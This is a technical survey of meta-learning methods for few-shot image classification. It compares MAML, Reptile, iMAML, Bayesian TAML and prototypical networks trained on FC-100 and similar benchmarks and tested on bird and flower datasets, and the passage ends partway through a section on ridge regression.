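# Few-shot image classifiers trained on one benchmark and tested on unrelated datasets

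## Few-shot tasks, the FC-100 benchmark and the datasets used as targets

Few-shot image classification is the task of telling new kinds of object apart after seeing one or a few labelled pictures of each. Ordinary neural-network classifiers need hundreds or thousands of pictures per class. Meta-learning, a common way to reduce this need, trains a network on many small classification problems, each with its own classes and a few examples, until it can learn a new one quickly. Researchers draw these problems from a benchmark, a labelled image collection with some classes set aside for testing, and usually report accuracy on those unseen classes. A harder test applies the trained network to an unrelated collection, such as photographs of birds or flowers. Accuracy can then rise or fall, and the difference between two methods can grow, shrink or reverse.

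### A task and its parts

An n-way k-shot task has n classes and k labelled images of each. A 5-way 1-shot task might, for example, have one labelled photograph each of a dolphin, a seal, a beetle, a bee and a fox. These five photographs are the support set, and the classifier has no other images from which to learn these classes. It must then assign each photograph in the query set, which contains unlabelled images of the same classes, to one of the five. *Learning to Balance* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used 15 query images per class, or 75 in a 5-way task. Random guessing would get about 15 of the 75 right, because chance accuracy is 1/n, which is 20% with five classes and 5% with twenty. A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 support images, but chance accuracy is still 20%.

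Class numbers apply only within a task. Dolphin may be class 1 in one task and class 4 in the next, so a network cannot memorise each class's number and has to infer it from the support set.

Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, set out the training recipe that most later work follows, on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". Each training step is itself a small task, which they call an episode (the two words are interchangeable). The step draws a few classes L at random, then a support set S and a batch B of query images from those classes. The network predicts the labels in B given S, and the step adjusts its weights θ to make the correct labels more probable. The next step starts over with other classes. Written out, training looks for

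$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{L}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{S,B}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\log P_{\theta}(y\mid x,S)\Big]\Big].$$

Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, describe the same arrangement as two nested loops. In the inner loop, an adaptation rule turns one task's support set into a classifier. The outer loop runs across tasks and changes what they share, mainly the backbone (the layers that turn an image into a feature vector).

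Meta-training is learning across the training classes, and meta-testing is scoring on tasks from unseen classes. Bertinetto and colleagues explain that ordinary image classification tests on new images from the training classes, while few-shot classification tests on new images from new classes. Within any one task, though, the support and query sets share their classes. Researchers use a third group of classes, for validation, to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

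Even 60 classes provide many tasks, since they contain about 5.5 million different sets of five. The score on any single task depends heavily on which images are drawn, so researchers average over many tasks. Bertinetto and colleagues used 10,000 test tasks for each accuracy they reported.

### FC-100 and the benchmarks beside it

Oreshkin, Rodriguez and Lacoste introduced FC-100 (Fewshot-CIFAR100) in *TADAM* (2018), alongside a new few-shot method. They wanted to check that their findings held beyond the standard benchmark, using one that was harder and quicker to experiment with. FC-100 is built from CIFAR-100, a 2009 dataset of 100 classes with 600 colour images each, all 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 superclasses of five. The flower superclass, for example, contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips (*FedGTEA*, 2025).

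Oreshkin and colleagues split CIFAR-100 by superclass, keeping the five classes in each superclass together, so that training and test classes would have as little in common as possible.

| Split | Superclasses | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Training (12) | fish; reptiles; trees; flowers; fruit and vegetables; food containers; furniture; electrical devices for the home; natural outdoor scenes; large man-made structures outdoors; two separate groups of vehicles | 60 |
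| Validation (4) | large carnivores; large omnivores and herbivores; non-insect invertebrates; small mammals | 20 |
| Test (4) | aquatic mammals; insects; medium mammals; people | 20 |

The FC-100 validation and test sets each contain four superclasses, though the main text of *TADAM* mistakenly gives five. Each set has 20 classes, with five in each superclass, and the paper's supplement names four superclasses for each set. *Task Augmentation by Rotating for Meta-Learning* (2020) also reports 12 superclasses for training, 4 for validation and 4 for test.

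The only animals in the FC-100 training split are fish and reptiles, while every class in the test split is a mammal, an insect or a person. A network trained on FC-100 is therefore tested on broad categories that were absent from its training data. The split also changes the make-up of the tasks, because Oreshkin and colleagues draw classes uniformly at random within each split. The test split has only four superclasses, so any five test classes include at least two from the same superclass. The training split has twelve, and about 45% of its five-class tasks contain no such pair.

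Mini-ImageNet was the most widely used benchmark. Vinyals and colleagues made it by choosing 100 random classes from ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, with 600 images per class at 84 by 84 pixels. They trained on 80 classes and tested on 20. Most later work, including that of Bertinetto and colleagues, uses Ravi and Larochelle's split instead, with 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing.

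CIFAR-FS, introduced by Bertinetto and colleagues, is the most useful benchmark to compare with FC-100 because both use the same images, the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 at 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-FS splits the classes at random into 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, without regard to superclass, so roses can be in the training set and tulips in the test set. Under a random split of this size, a given test class has on average 2.6 of its four superclass siblings among the training classes, and the chance that it has none is about 1.4%. In FC-100 a test class never has any, because the split keeps each superclass together.

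Prototypical networks are a simple few-shot method that assigns a query image to the class whose average feature vector is nearest. On 5-way 5-shot tasks, they reach 72.0% on CIFAR-FS in the comparison by Bertinetto and colleagues, and 51.1% on FC-100 in the one by Oreshkin and colleagues. Some of the 21-point difference could come from the two teams' code or training settings, but probably not much, because on mini-ImageNet the same method scores 65.4% with the first team and 67.7% with the second. Most of the difference seems to come from the choice of classes, since the two benchmarks share an image size and source collection.

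### Birds and flowers

Two datasets serve as the main targets for networks trained on these benchmarks. CUB-200-2011 (CUB) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, or about 59 per species. VGG Flowers, which Nilsback and Zisserman published in 2008, has between 40 and 258 images of each of its 102 kinds of flower. Neither was created as a few-shot benchmark, so researchers have to split the classes themselves. Lee and colleagues split CUB into 100 species for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing, and VGG Flowers into 71, 16 and 15 classes. *Meta-Learning with Neural Tangent Kernels* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same splits to test seven methods trained on mini-ImageNet or FC-100. After training on mini-ImageNet, all seven scored higher on VGG Flowers than on CUB.

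| Dataset | Pixels in few-shot use | Images per class | Classes for training / validation / test | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet | 84×84 | 600 | 64 / 16 / 20, at random | mixed objects and animals |
| CIFAR-FS | 32×32 | 600 | 64 / 16 / 20, at random | mixed objects and animals |
| FC-100 | 32×32 | 600 | 60 / 20 / 20, by superclass | mixed objects and animals |
| CUB | 84×84 | about 59 | 100 / 50 / 50 | bird species |
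| VGG Flowers | 84×84 | 40 to 258 | 71 / 16 / 15 | kinds of flower |

A test split of 15 flower classes allows only 3,003 different sets of five classes, compared with about 2.1 million for the 50 bird species.

The targets differ from FC-100 most plainly in resolution. Zhou and colleagues resized the bird and flower photographs to 84 by 84 pixels, almost seven times as many pixels as in an FC-100 image. But the experimenter chooses the size, and Lee and colleagues shrank VGG Flowers to 32 by 32 for an experiment in which it was one of the training sets. Two accuracies on VGG Flowers may therefore come from images of quite different resolutions.

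The targets are also fine-grained, meaning their classes are narrow varieties of one kind of thing. In a CUB task, the classifier must tell which of five bird species a picture shows, and the birds share a body plan and often a background. By contrast, only about one in 3,900 FC-100 test tasks draws all five classes from a single superclass, and even then the classes are as different as a beaver and a whale.

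The two targets differ in subject matter. FC-100's training split has five flower classes, so a network trained on it has practised telling roses from tulips. However, none of CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses is birds.

An early experiment by Vinyals and colleagues showed how much the fineness of the classes alone can matter. They ran two versions of a 5-way 1-shot test on the full ImageNet collection. One removed 118 random classes from training and tested on those, and the other did the same with all 118 classes of dog. They compared their own method, Matching Networks, with a baseline that used the features of an ordinary classifier to find the nearest support image. On the random classes, Matching Networks scored 93.2% and the baseline 87.6%, a lead of 5.6 points. On dogs, Matching Networks scored 58.8%, 1 point below the baseline's 59.8%.

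This change of sign is a rank reversal, though a one-point difference is weak evidence that the baseline is really better on dogs. The disappearance of a 5.6-point lead is harder to dismiss. Vinyals and colleagues suspected that the training tasks caused it, because they mixed random classes while the dog tasks consisted of similar ones. All the pictures came from the same source, so neither resolution nor photographic style can explain the result.

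### What counts as distribution shift

The dog experiment is a case of distribution shift because its test tasks come from a different distribution than its training tasks. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021) defines this formally. A task T is a source of pairs, each made up of a support set and a query set. Meta-training draws its tasks from a distribution $P_{\text{train}}(T)$ and meta-testing from $P_{\text{test}}(T)$. The evaluation is in-distribution if $P_{\text{train}} = P_{\text{test}}$ and out-of-distribution otherwise.

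By that definition, nearly every standard few-shot benchmark is already out-of-distribution, even without testing on an unrelated dataset such as bird images. The training and test tasks use different classes, so no test task could have come up in training. An obvious reply is that both sets of classes are samples from a larger pool, which would make the training and test tasks draws from one wide distribution.

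Setlur and colleagues answer with a counting argument. If meta-training uses 1,000 tasks of five classes each, it draws a class 5,000 times. With a pool of a few hundred classes, those draws will include practically all of them and leave almost none unseen for the test. With a pool of tens of thousands, they will include thousands of different classes, whereas mini-ImageNet has 64 for training. Neither case resembles the benchmarks people use. They add that splitting the classes at random does not help, because the tasks have to be random, not the classes.

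Many researchers use "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" differently. Lee and colleagues call it in-distribution when a network trains on CIFAR-FS and is tested on that dataset's unseen classes. Their out-of-distribution cases are a move from CIFAR-FS to photographs of digits and a move from mini-ImageNet to CUB, the latter because CUB is fine-grained and mini-ImageNet is not. Zhou and colleagues also reserve "out-of-distribution" for the bird and flower tests. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that their own usage conflicts with that of Lee and colleagues. They also mention that Triantafillou and others, in work on a benchmark made of many datasets, use "weak generalization" when the new classes come from a dataset used in training and "strong generalization" when they do not.

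The looser usage is somewhat defensible for mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS, because nobody chose their test classes for being unusual and so they are at least typical of their collections. This reasoning does not apply to FC-100, whose designers chose the split to make the training and test classes dissimilar.

From here on, "distribution shift" and "out-of-distribution" mean that the training and test task distributions differ, whether or not the dataset changes. Own-test accuracy is accuracy on the unseen classes of the source benchmark, which supplied the training tasks. A cross-dataset test draws its tasks from a different, target dataset such as CUB or VGG Flowers. Both involve distribution shift, so accuracy on the FC-100 test classes is not a shift-free baseline for measuring how much accuracy a method loses on CUB. A shift-free baseline needs new images of the training classes. Setlur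 and colleagues built several such baselines, and the methods they compared often ranked differently on them than on the usual test classes.

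## Adapting by gradient steps: MAML and its relatives

The most direct adaptation rule is to train the network further, with a few steps of gradient descent on the support set. Each step shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are). The network then classifies the query images. This fails when the starting weights are random. Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, trained a randomly initialized network this way on 20 handwritten characters with one example of each. It soon classified all 20 examples correctly but did badly on new drawings of the same characters.

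Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) learns the starting weights of a model that then adapts by gradient steps. Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). First-order MAML, Reptile, iMAML and Bayesian TAML modify it.

### How MAML learns its starting weights

One round of the outer loop goes as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of tasks from the source benchmark. On mini-ImageNet, Finn and colleagues used four tasks at a time for 1-shot training and two for 5-shot.
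2. For each task i, copy the current starting weights θ and take one or more gradient steps on the support set $S_i$. A single step of size α gives the adapted weights

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; S_i).$$

3. Classify the task's query set $Q_i$ with the adapted weights and compute the loss.
4. Add up the query losses and change the starting weights to lower the total, with a second step size β:

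$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\theta_i'; Q_i).$$

The next round discards the adapted copies and draws new tasks. Finn and colleagues ran 60,000 rounds.

The query loss in step 4 depends on θ only through the adapted weights, so good starting weights are those that become accurate after a few steps, whatever their accuracy beforehand. The unadapted network cannot beat chance on average, because the classes are numbered at random in each task.

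The gradient in step 4 has to pass back through the inner steps. For one inner step, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_i'; Q_i) = (I - \alpha H_i)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_i'; Q_i),$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of the support loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. It describes curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Five inner steps bring in five such factors. The software never builds these matrices, but it does need extra computation for every step, and it has to keep the whole sequence of steps in memory.

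At meta-testing, the network starts every new task from the same θ and takes gradient steps on that task's support set. Finn and colleagues chose the size and number of these steps by hand, although they mention that the step size could also be learned in training. For mini-ImageNet they used five steps of size 0.01 in training and ten at test time. Their other image benchmark was Omniglot, which has 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters. For 5-way Omniglot tasks they used one step of size 0.4 in training and three at test time. The step size they chose was 40 times larger for Omniglot, though the networks also differed somewhat.

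MAML therefore carries the starting weights, the step size and the number of steps unchanged to a target dataset. The normalisation does change, because these networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its mean and spread across a group of images. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, point out that Finn and colleagues classified all of a task's query images together, so the unlabelled query images affected one another's predictions. With their own method, Reptile, accuracy on 5-way 1-shot mini-ImageNet tasks was 47.07% when the network handled query images one at a time and 49.97% when it handled them together. Part of what looks like adaptation by gradient steps may therefore come from normalisation, which adjusts to the target's images without any labels.

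### A step size that suits one task and not another

An invented example with a single weight illustrates how a fixed step size can go wrong. Suppose the loss on a task is a parabola,

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \tfrac{a}{2}(w - c)^2,$$

where c is the best value of the weight and a is the curvature. A large a means steep sides. The gradient is a(w − c), so a step of size 0.8 multiplies the remaining error, w − c, by 1 − 0.8a. Suppose a researcher chose 0.8 because it works well on source tasks, where a = 1. The table follows the error over five steps, starting from 1, on a source task and on two target tasks with other curvatures.

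| Steps taken | Source task, a = 1 | Flatter target task, a = 0.25 | Steeper target task, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.512 | −2.74 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.410 | 3.84 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.328 | −5.38 |

On the source task, two steps remove 96% of the error. On the flatter task, five steps leave a third of the error, and removing 96% would take 15 steps. This is called under-adaptation, because adaptation stops before the classifier has fully used the information in the support set. On the steeper task, each step overshoots the best value and ends up further from it on the other side. After five steps, the error is more than five times what it was before adaptation.

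Taking more steps does not help on every task. Ten steps would cut the error on the flatter task to 0.11 but raise it to 29 on the steeper one, because a step size of 0.8 converges only if a is below 2.5. The step size has to change. Its ideal value is 1/a, which is 4 for the flatter task and 1/3 for the steeper one.

A real network has many weights, and its loss curves differently in different directions, so a single step size can be too small in some directions and too large in others on the same task. The outer loop also fits the starting weights θ to the step size used in training. Steps of that size from θ work on source tasks, but training does not ensure that they work on birds. The parabola shows only that both failures are possible, and finding out which occurs on a given target dataset requires measurement.

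### First-order MAML and Reptile

First-order MAML drops the factor $(I - \alpha H_i)$ from the outer gradient. The inner loop and the query loss are unchanged, but the outer update applies the query-loss gradient at the adapted weights directly to θ, as if those weights were θ plus a constant. This removes the second derivatives, and Finn and colleagues found that it made the network's computation about 33% faster with almost no loss of accuracy. On mini-ImageNet, first-order MAML scored 48.07% on 1-shot tasks and 63.15% on 5-shot tasks, compared with 48.70% and 63.11% for full MAML. Finn and colleagues suggest that networks of this type are almost linear over short distances, which would make most second derivatives close to zero.

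The first-order approximation still changes the training objective. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that first-order MAML has a bias relative to the true gradient that the method cannot reduce, and that Reptile's bias is unclear in general.

Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, is simpler still. It draws a task, trains on it for k steps to reach adapted weights φ, and moves the starting weights part of the way there:

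$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\varphi - \theta).$$

Reptile uses no query loss in training and does not need to split a task into support and query images. With one gradient step per task (k = 1), it is the same as ordinary training on all the tasks mixed together. This is no longer true for larger k, because the gradients at later steps depend on the weights produced by the earlier ones.

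Suppose the parabola example has two source tasks, one with curvature 1 and its best weight at 0, the other with curvature 0.25 and its best weight at 10, and the inner loop takes one step of size 0.8. MAML converges to a starting weight of 8, close to the flat task's solution, because a single step covers most of the distance to the steep task's solution but little of the distance to the flat one's. First-order MAML converges to 5, and Reptile to 2. The total loss after adaptation is 1.6 for MAML, 2.5 for first-order MAML and 5.2 for Reptile. With five inner steps, Reptile would converge to about 4. The differences are large because the invented step size is large relative to the curvature. When α times the curvature is close to zero, the factor that first-order MAML drops is close to 1, and accuracy should drop only slightly, as it did on mini-ImageNet.

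Nichol and colleagues reach a similar ordering for networks in general by expanding the three outer updates in powers of α. To first order, each update has two parts. One lowers the average loss of the unadapted network over all tasks. The other makes the gradients from different batches of the same task point in more similar directions, so that a step on one batch also helps on another. This second part produces fast learning, and its weight relative to the first is 2(k − 1)α in MAML, (k − 1)α in first-order MAML and (k − 1)α/2 in Reptile, where k is the number of batches in the inner sequence. The expansion holds only when αk is small.

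Reptile and first-order MAML have the same kinds of fixed settings as MAML, but Reptile's values are quite different. For mini-ImageNet, Nichol and colleagues trained with eight inner steps and adapted with 50 at test time. They used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients, with a base step size of 0.001. Because of this rescaling, the parabola arithmetic does not apply directly to Reptile. When Zhou and colleagues evaluated Reptile with ten test-time steps, to match MAML, it scored 49.70% on 1-shot and 65.91% on 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, almost the same as the 49.97% and 65.99% that Nichol and colleagues reported with 50. The number of test-time steps therefore seems to matter little, at least on the source benchmark.

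### iMAML: a pull towards the starting weights

MAML limits how far adaptation can go by stopping after a few steps. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, replaced this limit with an explicit penalty. In their method, implicit MAML or iMAML, the adapted weights for task i are the solution of

$$\varphi_i = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \mathcal{L}(\varphi; S_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \varphi - \theta \rVert^2.$$

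The first term fits the weights to the support set, and the second pulls them towards their starting point θ. A larger λ keeps them closer to it.

The constant λ plays much the same role as the step size in MAML. At the solution, the gradients of the support loss and the penalty cancel, which gives $\varphi_i = \theta - \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\varphi_i; S_i)$. This looks like a single MAML step of size 1/λ, except that the gradient is taken at the end point $\varphi_i$ instead of the starting point θ. *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) shows that replacing the support loss with its linear approximation at θ turns the iMAML problem into MAML's.

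The balance condition also yields the outer gradient without any record of the inner steps. Differentiating it with respect to θ gives

$$\frac{d\varphi_i}{d\theta} = \Big(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} H_i\Big)^{-1},$$

with the Hessian now taken at the solution. This matrix takes the place of MAML's chain of factors. In practice Rajeswaran and colleagues solve both problems approximately. A few gradient steps give $\varphi_i$, and five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve large linear systems, give the outer gradient. With no rounds at all, the procedure becomes first-order MAML.

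iMAML's main advantage is that its memory use does not grow with the number of inner steps. On 20-way Omniglot tasks, MAML filled a 12-gigabyte graphics card at about 16 steps. iMAML's penalty, which pulls the weights towards θ, also keeps the result dependent on the starting weight when the inner loop is long. In the parabola with a = 1, only 0.03% of the starting error survives five MAML steps, so the starting weight hardly affects the result and the outer loop has almost nothing to learn from.

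iMAML's accuracy gain over MAML was small. On 5-way 1-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, iMAML scored 48.96% with plain gradient descent in the inner loop and 49.30% with a more powerful optimiser. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe this as better than MAML (48.70%) and first-order MAML (48.07%), but each of these figures is uncertain by about 1.8 points either way, and Reptile scored higher than all of them, at 49.97%.

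For mini-ImageNet, Rajeswaran and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and took ten inner steps. θ, λ and the step count stay the same on a target dataset. If the inner problem is solved exactly, the parabola's error shrinks by the factor λ/(λ + a), which with λ = 0.5 is 0.33 on the source task, 0.67 on the flatter one and 0.14 on the steeper one. The exact solution never overshoots, however steep the task, though it still under-adapts on the flat one. But if ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.8 is used to find that solution on the steep task, it diverges even faster than MAML does, because the penalty adds to the curvature. Their second version avoids this with a line search, which chooses each step size by testing the support loss. It is the only variant here that adjusts its step sizes to the task by directly checking the target's own images.

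### Bayesian TAML: letting the support set change the rule

Lee and colleagues, whose *Learning to Balance* supplied the CUB and VGG Flowers splits, objected to just this rigidity. MAML uses one step size and one number of steps for every task, however many images the task has, and it assumes that the same starting weights will be equally useful for tasks unlike those in training. Their method, Bayesian TAML (task-adaptive meta-learning), adds three balancing terms, which a small extra network, the encoder, computes from each task's support set:

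$$\theta_0 = \theta * z, \qquad \theta_k = \theta_{k-1} - \gamma \circ \alpha \circ \sum_{c} \omega_c\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_{k-1}; S_c).$$

The term z is meant for unfamiliar tasks. It changes the starting weights before the first step by multiplying the filters in each layer of the backbone and shifting their biases. The term γ multiplies the step size by a separate value for each layer, so that the weights can move further on tasks with many images. The term $\omega_c$ weights the gradient from class c, whose support images are $S_c$, and should help classes with few images. The step size α is now a learned vector with a separate value for each weight.

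The encoder summarises each class by the mean, the variance and the number of its images, and then summarises the classes in the same way. The method is Bayesian because the encoder outputs a probability distribution for each balancing term instead of a single value. At test time the method draws several sets of values from these distributions, adapts once with each, and averages the predictions.

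This leaves less fixed than in MAML, but the encoder is trained on the source tasks and applied to the target unchanged. Its outputs vary with the target's support set, but it was never trained on a bird task, so it hasn't learned the right outputs for one. The ideal γ would be 5 on the flatter parabola and about 0.42 on the steeper one. Training only on tasks with a = 1 would not teach an encoder to produce either value.

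| Method | Learned on the source, then fixed | Chosen by hand, then fixed | Computed afresh from the target's support set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML and first-order MAML | starting weights | step size 0.01; 5 steps in training, 10 at test | adapted weights |
| Reptile | starting weights | Adam step size 0.001; 8 steps in training, 50 at test | adapted weights |
| iMAML | starting weights | λ = 0.5; 10 steps | adapted weights |
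| Bayesian TAML | starting weights, step size per weight, encoder | 5 steps in training, 10 at test | balancing terms, adapted weights |

The hand-chosen values are those of each method's original paper, for mini-ImageNet.

Lee and colleagues measured how far the adapted weights move from the starting point, using a version of their method with only the z term, trained on CIFAR-FS. The distance was 5.18 on tasks from CIFAR-FS. On tasks from SVHN, a dataset of photographed digits, it was 4.61 when they used only the average value of z, although unfamiliar tasks ought to need a larger change. When they drew random values of z and averaged the results, the distance for SVHN rose to 5.11. They conjecture that the randomness acts like a larger step size on unfamiliar tasks. The shorter distance fits the under-adaptation in the parabola, but distance alone does not show how much accuracy was lost.

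### What the original papers claimed about unfamiliar tasks

The 2017 MAML paper made no claim about a change of dataset. Like the 2019 iMAML paper, it formally assumes that test tasks come from the same distribution as training tasks. But it did report that the inner loop still works with more gradient steps than were used in training. Finn and colleagues trained a small network, using a single inner step, to fit sine waves of varying height and phase from a few points. Its error on new waves was 0.67 after one step, 0.38 after five and 0.35 after ten. Over the same range, the error of a network simply trained on all the waves together fell from 2.41 to 2.19.

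Later the same year, Finn and Levine compared MAML with SNAIL and MetaNet, two methods in which a trained network reads the support set and produces predictions or weights directly, without gradient descent. All three did about equally well on tasks like those in training. Finn and Levine then tested them on sine waves with larger amplitudes and different phases, and on handwritten digits stretched or sheared by increasing amounts. MAML lost less accuracy than the other two in both settings. Extra gradient steps helped most on the unfamiliar sine waves. On ordinary Omniglot tasks, a network trained with five gradient steps could take 100 at test time without losing accuracy.

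They also proved that a sufficiently deep network, after one gradient step from suitable starting weights, can approximate any learning procedure that does not depend on the order of the support examples. So learning only the starting weights loses no expressive power compared with using a network that reads in the whole support set. The theorem shows that such starting weights exist, but it does not guarantee that training on a source benchmark will find weights that work on a target dataset.

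The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one usually drawn from them. Shearing a digit still leaves a pen stroke on a plain background, a much smaller change than going from FC-100 objects to bird species. Both rivals were also methods that adapt using a trained network. The comparison does not cover prototypical networks, whose rule of averaging feature vectors is as fixed and simple as gradient descent.

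In 2018 Nichol and colleagues repeated the argument, presenting it as a general advantage of MAML that the learner "falls back on a sensible gradient-based learning algorithm" when given out-of-sample data. They cited Finn and Levine and ran no test of their own on a different dataset. But gradient descent is sensible only if its step size suits the task, as the parabola shows.

Lee and colleagues tested on photographs from unrelated datasets, training on mini-ImageNet and testing on CUB, and training on CIFAR-FS and testing on SVHN. Later researchers copied their set-up. Each task had five classes. In half the tasks, each class had its own random number of support images, between 1 and 50, and in the other half, all five classes had the same random number. Every method used the same four-layer backbone with 32 filters per layer. They trained each method three times and tested each trained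 network on 3,000 tasks. The accuracies have an uncertainty of about 0.2 percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-FS (own test) | SVHN | mini-ImageNet (own test) | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 71.55 | 45.17 | 66.64 | 65.77 |
| Meta-SGD (MAML with a learned step size per weight) | 72.71 | 46.45 | 69.95 | 65.94 |
| Prototypical networks | 73.24 | 42.91 | 69.11 | 60.80 |
| Proto-MAML | 71.80 | 40.16 | 68.96 | 61.77 |
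| Bayesian TAML | 75.15 | 51.87 | 71.46 | 71.71 |

Prototypical networks beat MAML by 1.7 points on CIFAR-FS and 2.5 on mini-ImageNet, but trail it by 2.3 on SVHN and 5.0 on CUB, the two target datasets. Lee and colleagues attribute this reversal to MAML's gradient steps, which let a classifier take in new information that a fixed feature space cannot.

Two of their own results count against such a simple explanation. Proto-MAML, which starts the final layer from the class averages and then takes gradient steps, did no better than prototypical networks on SVHN and only a point better on CUB. But they ran it with a step size of 0.0005, compared with 0.5 and 0.1 for MAML, so its steps may have been too small to change much. In a second experiment, they trained on aircraft, drawings and flowers together, and MAML beat prototypical networks on traffic signs (51.96% to 49.93%) but lost on pictures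 of clothing (63.10% to 64.26%).

Learned step sizes did not transfer especially well either. Meta-SGD led MAML by 3.3 points on mini-ImageNet, but its lead was 1.3 points on SVHN and 0.2 on CUB, the latter within the uncertainty.

Bayesian TAML's lead over MAML was larger on the targets than on the sources, at 6.7 points on SVHN against 3.6 on CIFAR-FS, and 5.9 on CUB against 4.8 on mini-ImageNet. Lee and colleagues took this as evidence that the method can move far from its starting weights when a task requires it. Their breakdown of the SVHN result suggests that most of the gain came from averaging over random draws of the balancing terms. With average values of those terms, Bayesian TAML scored 47.15%, less than a point above Meta-SGD, and averaging over random draws added the other 4.7 points. The larger effective step size they propose could explain this, but averaging the predictions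 of several classifiers often raises accuracy by itself, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. MAML's figure is also somewhat uncertain, since another table in the paper lists its SVHN accuracy as 41.81% instead of 45.17%.

Lee and colleagues also had to set MAML's step size separately for each source. They tried 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and chose 0.5 for CIFAR-FS with SVHN and 0.1 for mini-ImageNet with CUB. Since 0.5 was the largest value they tried, a larger one might have worked better. With these settings, a model trained on CIFAR-FS would adapt to the bird images in CUB with a step size five times that of a model trained on mini-ImageNet, because the step size was set for each source.

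Zhou and colleagues later modified this code for their own bird and flower tests, with 1 or 5 support images per class. Lee and colleagues had designed two of the three balancing terms, γ and ω, to correct for differences in the number of images between classes and between tasks. When every class and task has the same number, these two terms have nothing to correct, and only z keeps its original purpose. With one image per class, the encoder also has no variance within a class to measure.

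## Adapting by a formula: class averages, linear solvers and kernels

Gradient steps can overshoot or stop short because the experimenter fixes their size and number in advance. Other adaptation rules compute the classifier directly from the support set. The simplest rule averages each class's backbone feature vectors, and others solve for the best linear classifier on top of those vectors. Zhou and colleagues wrote a formula for the adapted output of the whole network.

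### Class averages

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, proposed the averaging rule. For each class k in a task, the backbone $f_\phi$ turns the support images $S_k$ into feature vectors, and the rule takes their mean, which it calls the prototype:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f_\phi(x_i).$$

A query image x then gets a probability for each class, which is higher the closer its feature vector lies to the prototype:

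$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f_\phi(x) - c_k\rVert^2)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-\lVert f_\phi(x) - c_j\rVert^2)}.$$

The outer loop adjusts the backbone so that the correct class becomes more probable. In a new task, the inner loop only takes the averages, so there is no step size or number of steps to choose. This works on bird photographs only if a backbone trained on other things places pictures of the same species close together.

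This classifier is linear in the features. When the squared distance is expanded, the term $\lVert f_\phi(x)\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves the score $2c_k \cdot f_\phi(x) - \lVert c_k\rVert^2$. The weights for a class depend only on that class's support images. The rule also treats all features alike, even if some are erratic on a new dataset.

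Snell and colleagues found that squared Euclidean distance gave much better accuracy than the cosine of the angle between vectors, which earlier methods used. They suspected this was because the mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the support images, while cosine distance has no such link to the mean. They also departed from the principle that training tasks should look like test tasks by training with more classes per task, but kept the number of support images per class the same. For 5-way tests on mini-ImageNet, they trained with 30 classes per task in the 1-shot case and 20 in the 5-shot case. They conjectured that harder tasks force the backbone to make finer distinctions.

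### Ridge regression and support vector machines

Averaging can misclassify an image when a feature varies widely within each class, as in this invented task with two classes, two support images per class and two features. Class A's support images have feature vectors (1, 3) and (1, −1), and class B's have (−1, 1) and (−1, −3). The first feature separates the classes perfectly, while the second varies more within each class than between them. The class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A query image at (0.5, −2) is closer to A on the first feature, but its squared distance is 9.25 to A's average and 3.25 to B's, so the averaging rule picks B.

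Ridge regression finds weights that predict the labels of the support images, with a penalty on large weights. With labels of +1 for A and −1 for B and a penalty of 1, it gives the first feature a weight of 0.76 and the second a weight of 0.04. The prediction for the query is 0.29, which is positive, so ridge regression picks A. It can discount the second feature because the support images show that it is erratic. A support set with only one image per class can't show this. In a two-class 1-shot task with feature vectors of equal length, ridge regression and averaging always choose the same class.

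Bertinetto and colleagues made ridge regression the inner loop of a meta-learning method. If the rows of X are the n support feature vectors, each of length e, and the rows of Y are the labels written as 0s and 1s, the weights are

$$W = \arg\min_W \lVert XW - Y\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y = X^\top (X X^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} Y.$$

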